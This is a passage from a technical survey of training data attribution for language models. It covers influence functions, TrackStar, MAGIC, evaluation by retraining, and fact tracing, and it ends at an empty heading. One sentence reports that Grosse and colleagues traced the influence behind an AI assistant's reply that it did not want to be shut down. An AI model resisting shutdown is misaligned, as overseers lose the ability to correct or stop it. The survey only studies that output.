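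EK-FAC makes the inverse fast to compute, but influence functions still need a gradient for every training text. For a full training collection, this takes about as much compute as pretraining the model, and a simple implementation repeats it for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One was to score only the 10,000 texts with the best word overlap with the query, which is a poor way to look for abstracted knowledge because it excludes texts that support an answer in different words. The other was to compress the query gradients so that one pass through the texts could serve many queries.

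Researchers can also compress the training gradients and store them for later queries. As Chang and colleagues describe it, TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, then estimates the curvature from these lists. The compression loses some information, and because it comes before the curvature correction, TRAK cannot correct individual parameters whose gradients are unusually large.

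TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' method, first divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size, which the training software has already recorded. It then compresses the result to a vector of 65,536 numbers, corrects it for curvature and scales it to length one. The curvature estimate includes gradients from the queries, which reduces the weight of features the queries share, such as a common question template. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search 365 million passages.

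Scaling each gradient to length one keeps passages with large gradients from dominating every ranking. The score then measures only how closely two gradients agree in direction, and no longer estimates how much the loss would change. Because the correction uses the whole set of queries, a sentence's score for the Warsaw question can depend on what other questions the researchers asked.

Two methods reduce storage further. RISE, from *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026), relies on gradients at the output layer, where its developers found the signal concentrated. It therefore misses any signal that appears only in the gradients of other layers. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) use EK-FAC to choose which directions to keep, then store only the gradient's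 sign along each one, plus one scale for each weight matrix.

For a model with 32 billion parameters, this reduced the storage for one training example from 62.4 gigabytes to 115.6 kilobytes. Computing and storing each example took 0.247 seconds on a single B200 chip. At that rate, a million examples would take about three days to process and fill 116 gigabytes. The 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches would take one chip 25 years and fill 370 terabytes. The researchers tested the method on fine-tuning data. For the larger models, they judged it by its agreement with EK-FAC, so they would not notice errors in EK-FAC itself.

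### Following the training path

TracIn uses checkpoints saved during training. At each one it multiplies the gradient of the training text by that of the query, and it adds up the products:

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_c \eta_c\, \nabla f(\theta_c)^\top \nabla \ell(z,\theta_c)$$

Here $\eta_c$ is the step size at checkpoint $c$. Like crediting improvements step by step, TracIn can favour early sentences. TracIn also omits the recursion's factor $(I - \eta H_t)$, which carries the effect of each step forward to the end of training.

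Zhu and Cangelosi describe SOURCE as a combination of unrolling and the influence formula. It is meant to give better estimates for models that have no single best solution or are trained in several stages. It doesn't track every training step exactly, so it needs less computation than full unrolling.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the derivative exactly. They fix the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so the same training data always produce the same model. They differentiate the query's loss backwards through the whole training run, which gives its derivative with respect to every training text's weight at once. This method doesn't require training to reach a minimum, and it doesn't use an inverse Hessian.

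The method needs smooth training, in which doubling a small change in weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so developers may have to alter them. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the underlying technique, applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

MAGIC takes about as much computation as another training run for each query. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of these computations in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. One backward pass can return the scores for a weighted combination of queries, so they run a few well-chosen combinations and estimate each query's scores from the results. Each backward pass requires an additional forward pass. They tested the method on models with up to 92 million parameters. The reduction depends on queries sharing influential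 texts, so the method would probably help least with a query like the locker code, whose only source influences no other query.

### Why well-learned text leaves a weak signal

A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, the gradient of the loss $-\ln p$ with respect to its score is $-(1-p)$. The gradients for all the other tokens' scores add up to $1-p$. The whole gradient therefore shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. Other things being equal, a token that the model predicts with a probability of 0.5 produces a parameter gradient 500 times as large as one that it predicts with a probability of 0.999.

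Redundancy in the training data lowers a sentence's estimated influence. After training on thousands of sentences about Warsaw, the model predicts the word "Warsaw" confidently in each of them, so each has a small gradient. Deng and colleagues cite Hammoudeh and Lowd, who criticize influence functions for ranking confidently predicted training texts as uninfluential and call this a low-loss penalty.

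Some of the penalty is deserved, since removing one of many such sentences really does have little effect. Suppose a model with one parameter trains on 1,000 sentences that begin "The capital of Poland is", and a share $p$ of them continue with "Warsaw". The middle two columns give the rise in the query's loss, in millionths, after the removal of one "Warsaw" sentence:

| $p$ | Actual retraining | Influence function with damping of 0.01 | Plain gradient product |
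|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 962 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 111 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.000001 |

From the first row to the last, the real effect falls by a factor of about 1,000 and the gradient product by a factor of 250,000. The factor $1-p$ enters the product twice, through the training sentence and through the query. The inverse Hessian would cancel one of them, because the curvature, $p(1-p)$, shrinks too, but damping mostly prevents this once the curvature is well below it. In the last row, the estimate is 11 times too low.

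A model can also be confident in an answer that it learned from a single source. Suppose a model trains on a million sentences and gives a probability of 0.999 both to the locker code, which one notice states, and to "Warsaw", which 1,000 sentences state, and that a separate parameter controls each answer. Without damping, the notice would score 0.001, which is 1,000 times as much as one Warsaw sentence, because 1,000 sentences constrain the Warsaw parameter and only one constrains the code's. With damping of 0.001, the notice and a Warsaw sentence would each score about one billionth, even though retraining without the notice would raise the loss on the code by about 9.2. A low influence score for a confident answer is therefore not evidence that the answer has many sources.

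TrackStar scales each gradient to length one, which removes the factor $1-p$ if the text has only one token to predict. In a longer text, tokens that the model predicts with high probability still contribute little to the direction of the total gradient, so a surprising name elsewhere in a sentence that mentions Warsaw could affect the sentence's ranking more than the word "Warsaw" does.

Adding up scores to estimate a group effect also fails for redundant texts, even when the scores are exact derivatives like MAGIC's. In the earlier toy model with ten documents, the derivatives add up to 0.007, but the group effect is 0.999. Bae and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in a small image classifier, where the straight-line estimate's error rose sharply as they removed more of the training data.

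## Tests of influence scores against retraining and known sources

Researchers have judged influence scores by three standards. Some retrain models and check whether the scores predicted the result. Some check whether the highest-scoring texts state the fact the model gave. Others check whether those texts have a relevant property, such as a grammatical pattern. A method can do well by one standard and badly by another, because the texts that state a fact are often not the ones that changed the model's answer.

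### Predicting the result of retraining

Because the effect of removing one item is usually smaller than the noise between training runs, researchers often test scores on large subsets instead. They train models on random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data and measure each model's loss on a query. For each subset they also add up the scores of the texts in it. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, describe as a standard way to evaluate attribution, compares the two results:

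$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(\theta_{S_i})\big\}_{i=1}^{m},\; \big\{-\textstyle\sum_{z \in S_i} s(z)\big\}_{i=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the loss on the query and $s(z)$ is the score of text $z$, which is positive if the text supports the output. The Spearman correlation $\rho$ between two rankings is 1 if they have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose the training data consist of four texts. A and B are near-copies that state the Warsaw fact, C says that the Polish parliament sits in Warsaw, and D is irrelevant. An attribution method scores them 4, 3, 2 and 0. The experimenter trains a model on each pair:

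| Training texts | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss on the query | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 |
| A and C | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B and C | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| A and D | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 4 |
| B and D | 3 | 5 | 1.1 | 5 |
| C and D | 2 | 6 | 1.8 | 6 |

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is 0.83. The method makes only one mistake. It ranks the two near-copies first because it adds their scores as if the second copy were as useful as the first.

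The LDS depends only on rankings, so it would still be 0.83 if all the scores were a hundred times too large. A high LDS is therefore no evidence that the scores are the right size, which matters to anyone who wants to use them to set payments.

A low LDS can also come from randomness in training rather than the attribution method. If chance causes half the variation in loss between the retrained models, even perfect predictions will score only about 0.7. Training ten models on each subset and averaging their losses would raise that limit to about 0.95. Khaddaj and colleagues measured an LDS of at most about 0.21 for classifiers trained on ImageNet, and blame both the randomness of training and the attribution methods.

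The LDS also works better for some queries than for others. If each subset is a random half of the data, about half the subsets contain the locker notice, and models trained on those subsets have a far lower loss on the code. A method that gave a very high score to the notice and random scores to everything else would get an LDS of about 0.75. But if 5,000 sentences state the Warsaw fact, almost every subset contains between 2,400 and 2,600 of them. The loss on "Warsaw" then hardly varies except by chance, so even a perfect method would get an LDS close to zero.

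### Early doubts about influence functions

The neural network in Koh and Liang's early success had only 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested other networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. On a dataset of 150 flowers, influence estimates for a very small network correlated with retraining at 0.97 when training included weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and at 0.51 when it did not. Widening a one-layer network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. On ImageNet, even the effects measured by retraining were noisy.

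Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the flower experiment 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of width or depth. Larger networks trained on larger datasets still had low correlations, but Epifano and colleagues thought the test itself might be the cause. To save time, experimenters had continued training the finished network without the removed item instead of starting again. When Epifano and colleagues did this with a handwritten-digit classifier, its test loss jumped sharply, which suggests that the network had left the minimum it started from. The measured change would then include more than the effect of removing the item. They also show two networks with the same correlation (0.85), but the estimated effects matched the measured ones in only one.

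These doubts concerned the first standard, and Bae and colleagues replied that the damped formula estimates something other than retraining from scratch. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, applied the third standard. They fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on data from several classes, then checked whether the most influential example for each output came from the expected class. When 8% of the examples were harmful, three influence methods traced harmful answers from Llama 2 to harmful examples at most 7.3% of the time. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts succeeded 97.7% of the time. For simple arithmetic problems, however, the influence methods were right at least 98% of the time with Llama 2.

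Li and colleagues give three explanations. Damping can make the curvature correction almost useless, it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has converged, and changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. For the last, they report that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama 2's parameters equally far, although the model complied with 91% of harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning and under 1% after harmless fine-tuning. This argument seems weak because the influence formula multiplies the parameter change by the query's gradient, so the score depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

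An example from the expected class also may not be one that changed the model most. Li and colleagues partly answered this objection by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. On two of three tasks, the models did better with examples chosen by comparing representations. This is good evidence that those examples were useful for training, but Li and colleagues did not test the effect of removing them.

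### Word matching and influence

*Fact tracing* means looking for the training texts behind a factual answer. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced two datasets for testing it, one of real facts and one of invented ones. For the real facts, as *TRAK* (2023) explains, experimenters fine-tune a model on short Wikipedia texts and check whether an attribution method ranks the texts that express a given fact highest. In the original tests, BM25 did better than the influence method TracIn, even though BM25 doesn't use the model. BM25 is an old search formula that scores a text by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight.

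Chang and colleagues compared BM25 with their own method, TrackStar, on 5,415 facts. They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then the 365 million passages they had trained their model on. They also tested Gecko, which matches texts by meaning. For each method, they recorded how often a text stating the fact appeared in the top ten results and how much, on average, one extra training step on one of those ten texts raised the probability of the correct answer.

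| Texts searched | Method | Facts with a supporting text in the top ten | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Gecko | 79.4% | 0.31% |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90% |
| Training passages | BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Training passages | Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Training passages | TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

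BM25 and Gecko were much better at finding texts that stated the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding texts that made the model more likely to give the answer. The figures for training passages are less exact, because Chang and colleagues used another model to judge whether a passage stated a fact. In a manual check, 13% of its positive judgements and 11% of its negative ones were wrong.

The size of the search also affects the results. Earlier tests mixed the right sentences with only 300 others. In that setting, Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. This measure is 1 if a fact-stating sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When TRAK searched all 19.6 million sentences, its mean reciprocal rank fell to 0.001.

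TrackStar was also worse at finding passages that stated very common facts. For facts whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 training passages, almost 40% of its top ten passages stated the fact. The share was lower for facts with at least 10,000 such passages. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learns common facts early, so passages stating them would give only a weak signal by the end of training.

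Influence methods are not always better at finding texts that affect the model's output. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small model on Wikipedia texts, had it write sentences, and looked for the training texts behind each one. They then trained the model for one step on each method's top ten texts together. BM25's texts changed the sentence's probability by 57% on average, TrackStar's by 8.9%, and random texts by 8.8%.

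Several differences could explain the conflict. Berdoz and colleagues counted falls in probability as well as rises, used whole generated sentences instead of short answers, and left out TrackStar's correction for features that the queries share. They also proposed a rival method, which trains the model briefly towards and away from the output and looks for the training texts whose loss changes most. To compare methods, they retrained another small model without the top texts each method chose for four outputs. Removing their own method's choices raised the loss more than removing those of BM25, Gecko or TrackStar, but four outputs are too few to settle which method is best.

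Finding a source with BM25 is easy when a query contains a rare name, because few other texts will mention it. To make word matching harder, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and on decoys. The decoys kept an article's topic and much of its wording but removed or changed the answers. They also disguised some questions, for example by surrounding them with irrelevant text. The best of eleven standard search methods put a correct source in its top ten 37.3% of the time. A ranking model trained to reject the decoys raised this to 52.2%. These results measure whether a source supports an answer, and the experimenters did not test the sources' influence by retraining the models without them.

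### Invented facts in up to fifty documents

Earlier benchmarks differed in so many ways that it was hard to tell why a method failed. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, therefore invented facts and varied one feature of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on two kinds of facts. Some described functions that always return the same value, and others gave rules for sorting objects, such as sending vehicles to a queue called "Birch" or "Cedar" depending on whether they had stalled. The test questions used a format that did not appear in the documents stating the facts.

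The main comparison used 50 facts, each stated in $N$ differently worded documents, with $N$ between 1 and 50. Yu and colleagues measured recall, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that a method placed in its top $N$. Random ranking would give a recall of 0.02 for every $N$, so a drop in recall at larger $N$ would not be due to a lower chance level.

For the made-up functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with fifty. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35. When Yu and colleagues added an equal number of decoys, which used the same format as the questions but described irrelevant functions, TRAK's recall fell to almost zero for every $N$. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well on both tasks because the function names and the words in the rules linked the questions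 to the right documents.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues split each document's score into contributions from its tokens. A few tokens carried most of the relevant signal, and averaging over the document buried it. The usual loss made this worse by giving confidently predicted tokens almost no weight. They replaced it with the negative log-odds:

$$\ell_{\text{odds}} = -\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad \nabla(-\ln p) = (1-p)\,\nabla \ell_{\text{odds}}$$

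The two gradients point in the same direction, but the log-odds gradient lacks the factor $1-p$, so a document's answer token can still contribute to the influence score even if the model has learned it well.

Their other change was to average only the highest token scores in each document. Suppose a document has 100 tokens, of which two are relevant and score 5 each, while the other 98 have random scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average over all tokens is 0.1, which is only one standard deviation of that average above the expected value for an irrelevant document. The average of the top ten tokens is about 2.5, compared with about 1.75 for an irrelevant document, a gap of almost four standard deviations of the top-ten average.

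In one test with decoys and fifty documents per fact, Yu and colleagues applied the two changes to plain gradient products:

| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Random ranking would give a recall of 0.01 in this test, since the decoys double the number of documents. Averaged over all the settings, the two changes together raised recall by 35 percentage points for TrackStar and by 72 for plain gradient products. The gains for four other methods fell between these.

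Much of the original failure therefore came from the estimators. Redundancy explains why each of fifty documents should have a small effect, but not why so many irrelevant documents ranked higher. Yu and colleagues found the right documents by weighting the same model's gradients differently.

However, a better ranking of sources is not necessarily a better estimate of the leave-one-out effect, since the low scores of well-learned texts are partly accurate. Dropping the factor $1-p$ makes sense for someone who wants to find all the documents behind a fact.

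Yu and colleagues also tested the change by retraining, using the older benchmark of real facts. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained with eight random seeds and measured how far accuracy on the facts fell. When they removed the most documents, the log-odds loss increased the drop for TRAK from 8% to 40%. With both changes, the drop grew from 7% to 23% for plain gradient products and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Choosing the top tokens changed the drop here by no more than six points in either direction.

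The log-odds loss improved results by both the first and second standards. The evidence for top-token scoring is narrower. The best number of tokens differed between tasks, and an auditor without known sources would have no obvious way to choose it. The invented facts also all had one-token answers, whereas an answer of several sentences may depend on different documents at different points.

### Retraining without a property

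Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to check the third standard. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every sentence they could find that had it. They trained one model on all the data and another on the remaining sentences. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked whether influence methods ranked the removed sentences highly for those items.

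Their models resembled GPT-2 and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For grammar, they used pairs of a correct and an incorrect sentence. They scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one, so that features the two versions shared would largely cancel out. The table gives the best precision, meaning the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property, for the models trained on the most data:

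| Property | Example | Best precision |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a word for quantity | There are few cars | 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | up to 51% |
| Word order in "which" questions | Which girls ran? | up to 51% |
| Agreement of "himself" or "herself" | The boy hurt himself | 30% |
| Facts, in a collection of openly licensed text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
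| Facts, in Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% |

Some of the apparent errors look reasonable. "The boy hurt his knee" does not contain "himself", but it can still support "The boy hurt himself" by linking "boy" with a masculine word. Dai and colleagues removed such indirect evidence for grammar and found that it can matter a great deal. Sindlinger and colleagues counted such evidence as a miss, so low precision on grammar partly results from how they defined the property.

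BM25 reached 100% for "himself" and "herself" because matching the words was enough. It did not beat the best influence method on anything else in the table. The subtraction also needs an incorrect version of the sentence, which a user trying to explain a model's answer may not have. Without that version, the ranking stayed similar for "there", questions and facts, but was not enough for the other two patterns.

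Accuracy on facts fell surprisingly little after retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that named both entities in a fact, and those that named only one unless that entity had at least 30,000 mentions. They tested facts with at least ten sentences naming both entities, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose it in three different wordings. Accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% for the model trained on openly licensed text, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for the one trained on Wikipedia. For "anymore" and similar words, it fell from 86% to 54%.

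These drops did not involve any influence method, so a poor estimator cannot explain them. Sentences about very common entities remained in the data, related facts may have helped the models guess, and the filters may have missed some names. When a model still gets a fact right without the obvious sentences, it is hard to say which sentences an influence method should find.

The small overall drop combines losses and gains. Of the 601 facts tested with openly licensed text, the full model knew 52 that the filtered model did not. A net fall of 3.7 points is about 22 facts, so the filtered model must have gained about 30. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. But the two models also saw their data in different orders, and there was only one of each. If chance produced some of the gains, it probably produced some of the losses too. Some of the 52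 facts used to test the influence methods may therefore not have depended on the removed sentences.

The test also defined a correct source strictly. A top-ranked sentence counted as a hit only if it named both entities in the fact, even though the filter had also removed sentences that named only one. An influence method could lose precision by ranking a one-entity sentence highly, even if removing that sentence had helped cause the model to lose the fact. So the 35% figure is poor evidence about how well influence scores predict the results of retraining, but users should still expect that most of the top ten sentences will not name both entities.

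### Methods that follow the training run

Methods that follow a training run step by step allow a cleaner test of the estimator, because experimenters can check them against the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, which is free of differences between random seeds. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, used this test to separate the sources of error. (Deng was also the lead author of the earlier survey of data attribution.)

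They found that a large error came from assuming the wrong training rule. Existing methods assume that each step subtracts a multiple of the gradient. Developers of language models nearly always use a rule called AdamW instead:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t} + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\hat{m}_t$ and $\hat{v}_t$ are running averages of the gradient and of its square, $\lambda$ sets the weight decay, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A text therefore affects later steps through the running averages as well as the parameters. Because the squared gradient appears in the denominator, the effect of removing a text is no longer proportional to its gradient.

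Deng and colleagues worked out how a small change passes through both averages and compared their estimates with the actual effects of removal. The last two columns are Spearman correlations:

| Model | Step size | Assuming plain gradient steps | Assuming AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image classifier | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
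| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correct rule improved the estimates in every case, but they were still poor when the steps were large. Most of the remaining error came from treating a curved response as a straight line. This error grows with step size and accumulates over the rest of the run. In the image classifiers, the estimates ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly if the batch came just before the end of training, and less well the earlier it came. The locker notice would therefore be easier to trace if the model trained on it late.

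MAGIC avoids errors in the training rule by differentiating the actual steps, but it still gives only a derivative. According to *MathaMAGICal* (2026), the calculation can also produce numbers too large for the computer to represent when it runs back through thousands of pretraining steps. Researchers can stabilise the calculation to get usable scores, but they still have to retrain the model to check whether those scores predict the effect of removing data.

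### From small models to large ones

Almost all of these tests used small models or fine-tuning, because retraining a large model even once is expensive. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that experiments on small models cannot establish that a result holds for large ones without a check at a larger scale. Predictions from small models are sometimes accurate. In one case, developers correctly predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But such predictions have often failed when the mixture of training data or another part of the training procedure changed.

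Khaddaj and colleagues tested the effect of model size. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten selections of data and compared their losses on six test sets. In general, data that helped the small models also helped the largest. This was true even of small models trained with 175 times less computing power than the largest, and even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing.

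The agreement was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest models. SQuAD tests reading comprehension and TriviaQA tests general knowledge, so facts may be among the things that carry over least well between model sizes. The experiment also compared whole selections of data, and a small model could respond to these as a large one does without depending on the same individual sentences. Khaddaj and colleagues tested scores for individual training items in image classifiers. On ImageNet, scores from classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller than the largest one predicted its losses almost as well as its own scores did, with an LDS of 0.19 compared with 0.21. But both figures are low, so the largest classifier did poorly at attribution, and the result mostly shows that the small ones did nearly as well as it did.

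Fine-tuning experiments raise a separate problem because they often repeat a small set of documents several times. König and colleagues warn that such experiments overestimate how much private information a model would leak after pretraining, since models tend to forget texts they saw once, early on. For the same reason, Yu and colleagues' method would probably achieve lower recall for a fact from early in pretraining than it did for invented facts.

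The factor $1-p$ comes from the usual loss, and the error from ignoring AdamW comes from the training rule, so both should affect models of any size, though perhaps to different degrees. Results from small models are much less useful for predicting how often influence methods find texts that state a fact. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar became better at this as model size increased from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and as training went on. Yet Sindlinger and colleagues cite experiments by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

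## Whether patterns of influence separate recall from abstraction

Even if individual influence scores are unreliable, their pattern might distinguish recall from abstraction. One proposal is that recall concentrates influence on a few texts and abstraction spreads it over many. The locker code, for example, should have one dominant source, while "Warsaw" should have thousands of weak ones. If so, an auditor could classify an output from its scores without reading any of the texts.

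### The effective number of sources

To measure concentration, an auditor can discard the negative scores and divide each positive score by their total. This gives every text a share $s_i$, and the effective number of sources is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If one text has a share of 0.9 and a hundred others have 0.001 each, the effective number of texts is about 1.2. If a thousand texts have equal shares, it is 1,000.

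The effective number depends on how many texts the auditor scores. Suppose the locker notice has a score of 1 and is the only real source of the code, and a million irrelevant texts get random scores with a standard deviation of 0.00001. Their positive scores add up to about 4, so the notice's share falls to 20% and the effective number rises to 25. With ten million irrelevant texts, it would be about 1,700. Grosse and colleagues warn that their own figures may understate how concentrated influence is, because they too add up only positive scores.

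### Influence in large models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues scored over 5 million training sequences against each query in a set. For most queries, the 500 highest scores followed a power law, with a few very high scores and a long tail of lower ones. For a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences held between 12% and 52% of the positive influence. That 1% is about 50,000 sequences, so even this share of the influence was spread across many of them.

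A score of 1 would mean that adding another copy of the text multiplies the probability of the whole output by about 2.7. None of the eight queries they plotted had a text that scored that high, and scores above 0.1 were rare. They concluded that the model had learned these outputs from many texts together.

The influential texts also became more abstractly related to the query as models grew. One query was an AI assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, they included a scene in which a spaceship's computer talks with its crew about being left behind, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

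To check that their method could detect recitation, Grosse and colleagues also tested it on six famous passages that the model could complete. For each one, the 100 most influential texts all contained nearly the same passage. The top score was 0.452 for part of the Gettysburg Address but only 0.009 for the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*. The top text for an ordinary fact, that the Consumer Price Index measures inflation, scored 0.055. A high score for a single text is therefore a poor test for recitation, which in these cases was recognizable from the wording of the top texts.

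### Facts compared with reasoning

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared how pretraining documents influence factual and mathematical answers. They asked each of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations. They used EK-FAC to score the influence of 5 million 512-token pretraining documents on each answer, then divided the scores by the amount of information in the answer so that long and short answers were comparable.

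| Finding | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer found in the top 500 documents, smaller model | 55% | 7.4% |
| Answer found in the top 500 documents, larger model | 30% | 0% |
| Total influence per unit of information | usually higher | usually lower |
| Same documents influential for different questions of one type | mostly no | often yes |
| Share of influence held by the top documents, larger model | slightly lower | slightly higher |

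The last row contradicts the proposal, which predicts that influence is spread more widely for reasoning questions than for factual ones. For the larger model, it was spread slightly less widely. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to learn it, which would spread the influence for factual questions. They also say the difference could be noise, since the top document for the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

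The fourth row is more promising. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers. Questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly lacked this correlation, although similar answer formatting explained some of the correlation. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included some that showed how to calculate a slope in code or mathematics.

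Finding that the same documents influence a model's answers to different questions therefore seems a better sign of abstraction than finding that influence is spread over many documents. This sign could still mislead an auditor who asked the model to recite two paragraphs of the same licence, because the same copies of the licence would influence both answers. To rule out this kind of recall, the auditor needs questions with different answers that follow from a common rule.

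The documents were also only a sample of the pretraining data. If a model had learned its arithmetic from a few rare documents, the sample could have missed them and left only weak influences. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents in the sample that contained answers to individual steps but did not rank in the top 500. The objection is stronger for a fact with one source. If the sample missed the locker notice, the remaining scores would make the code look like abstracted knowledge.

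### Following the frequencies in the training data

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, avoided influence scores at first and counted phrases instead. (This is a different Wang from the one behind the work on Shapley values.) They paired a phrase $x$ from a question with a related phrase $y$ from its answer and calculated

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{documents containing both } x \text{ and } y}{\text{occurrences of } x}$$

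They then measured the rank correlation between these values and the probabilities a language model assigned to the answer phrases. They call a high correlation "distributional memorization".

In the Pythia models, the correlation exceeded 0.35 for TriviaQA, the test of general knowledge, and 0.25 for the fact-based parts of MMLU, a broad exam. It was not significant for translation or school mathematics. Larger models did better on both TriviaQA and MMLU, but their correlations were higher on TriviaQA and lower on MMLU.

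Wang and colleagues also scored 50 documents for each test question using gradient products summed over checkpoints, as in TracIn. Documents with both phrases had more influence than documents with only the answer phrase. This suggests that the counts identify texts that contributed, although a gradient product only roughly estimates the effect of removing a text.

Their definition of memorization differs from verbatim recall. A model that is confident about Warsaw because thousands of differently worded documents link Warsaw with Poland would count as memorizing, even though its knowledge is abstracted. The correlation also describes a whole set of questions, so it can't classify a single answer.

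### A copied licence and a paraphrased article

Even with perfect influence scores, the proposal would misclassify two kinds of output. If the training data contains a thousand identical copies of a software licence, the effective number is 1,000, which looks like abstraction even if the model recites the licence word for word. The gist of a single news article would be mistaken for recall because its effective number is near 1, even if the model cannot reproduce one sentence of the article. Both errors occur because concentration measures, at best, the number of sources, while the proposal uses it to infer whether the model kept their wording or only their content.

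The first error also occurs in practice. In the experiment by Meeus and colleagues, near-duplicates shared the influence almost equally, yet the model reproduced answers that had near-duplicates much better than unique ones.

An auditor can correct the first error by grouping near-copies and measuring the effect of each group as a whole. If a thousand differently worded sentences state the Warsaw fact and all have equal influence, the effective numbers are:

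| Output | Every text separate | Near-copies grouped | Texts with the same meaning grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locker code, from one notice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recited licence, from a thousand copies | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Gist of one article | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warsaw fact, from a thousand wordings | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

Grouping near-copies separates the licence from the Warsaw fact, but the article still looks the same as the locker code. Grouping by meaning merges too much, because it reduces the Warsaw fact to a single source as well.

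The boundaries of a group are also hard to define. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes how models can piece together a memorized passage from texts that only partly overlap. If text A overlaps with B, and B with C, then A and C may belong to the same group without sharing a phrase. Ten newspapers might also rewrite one press agency report so thoroughly that an auditor would count ten groups, although all the information came from one reporter.

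### Changing the prompt

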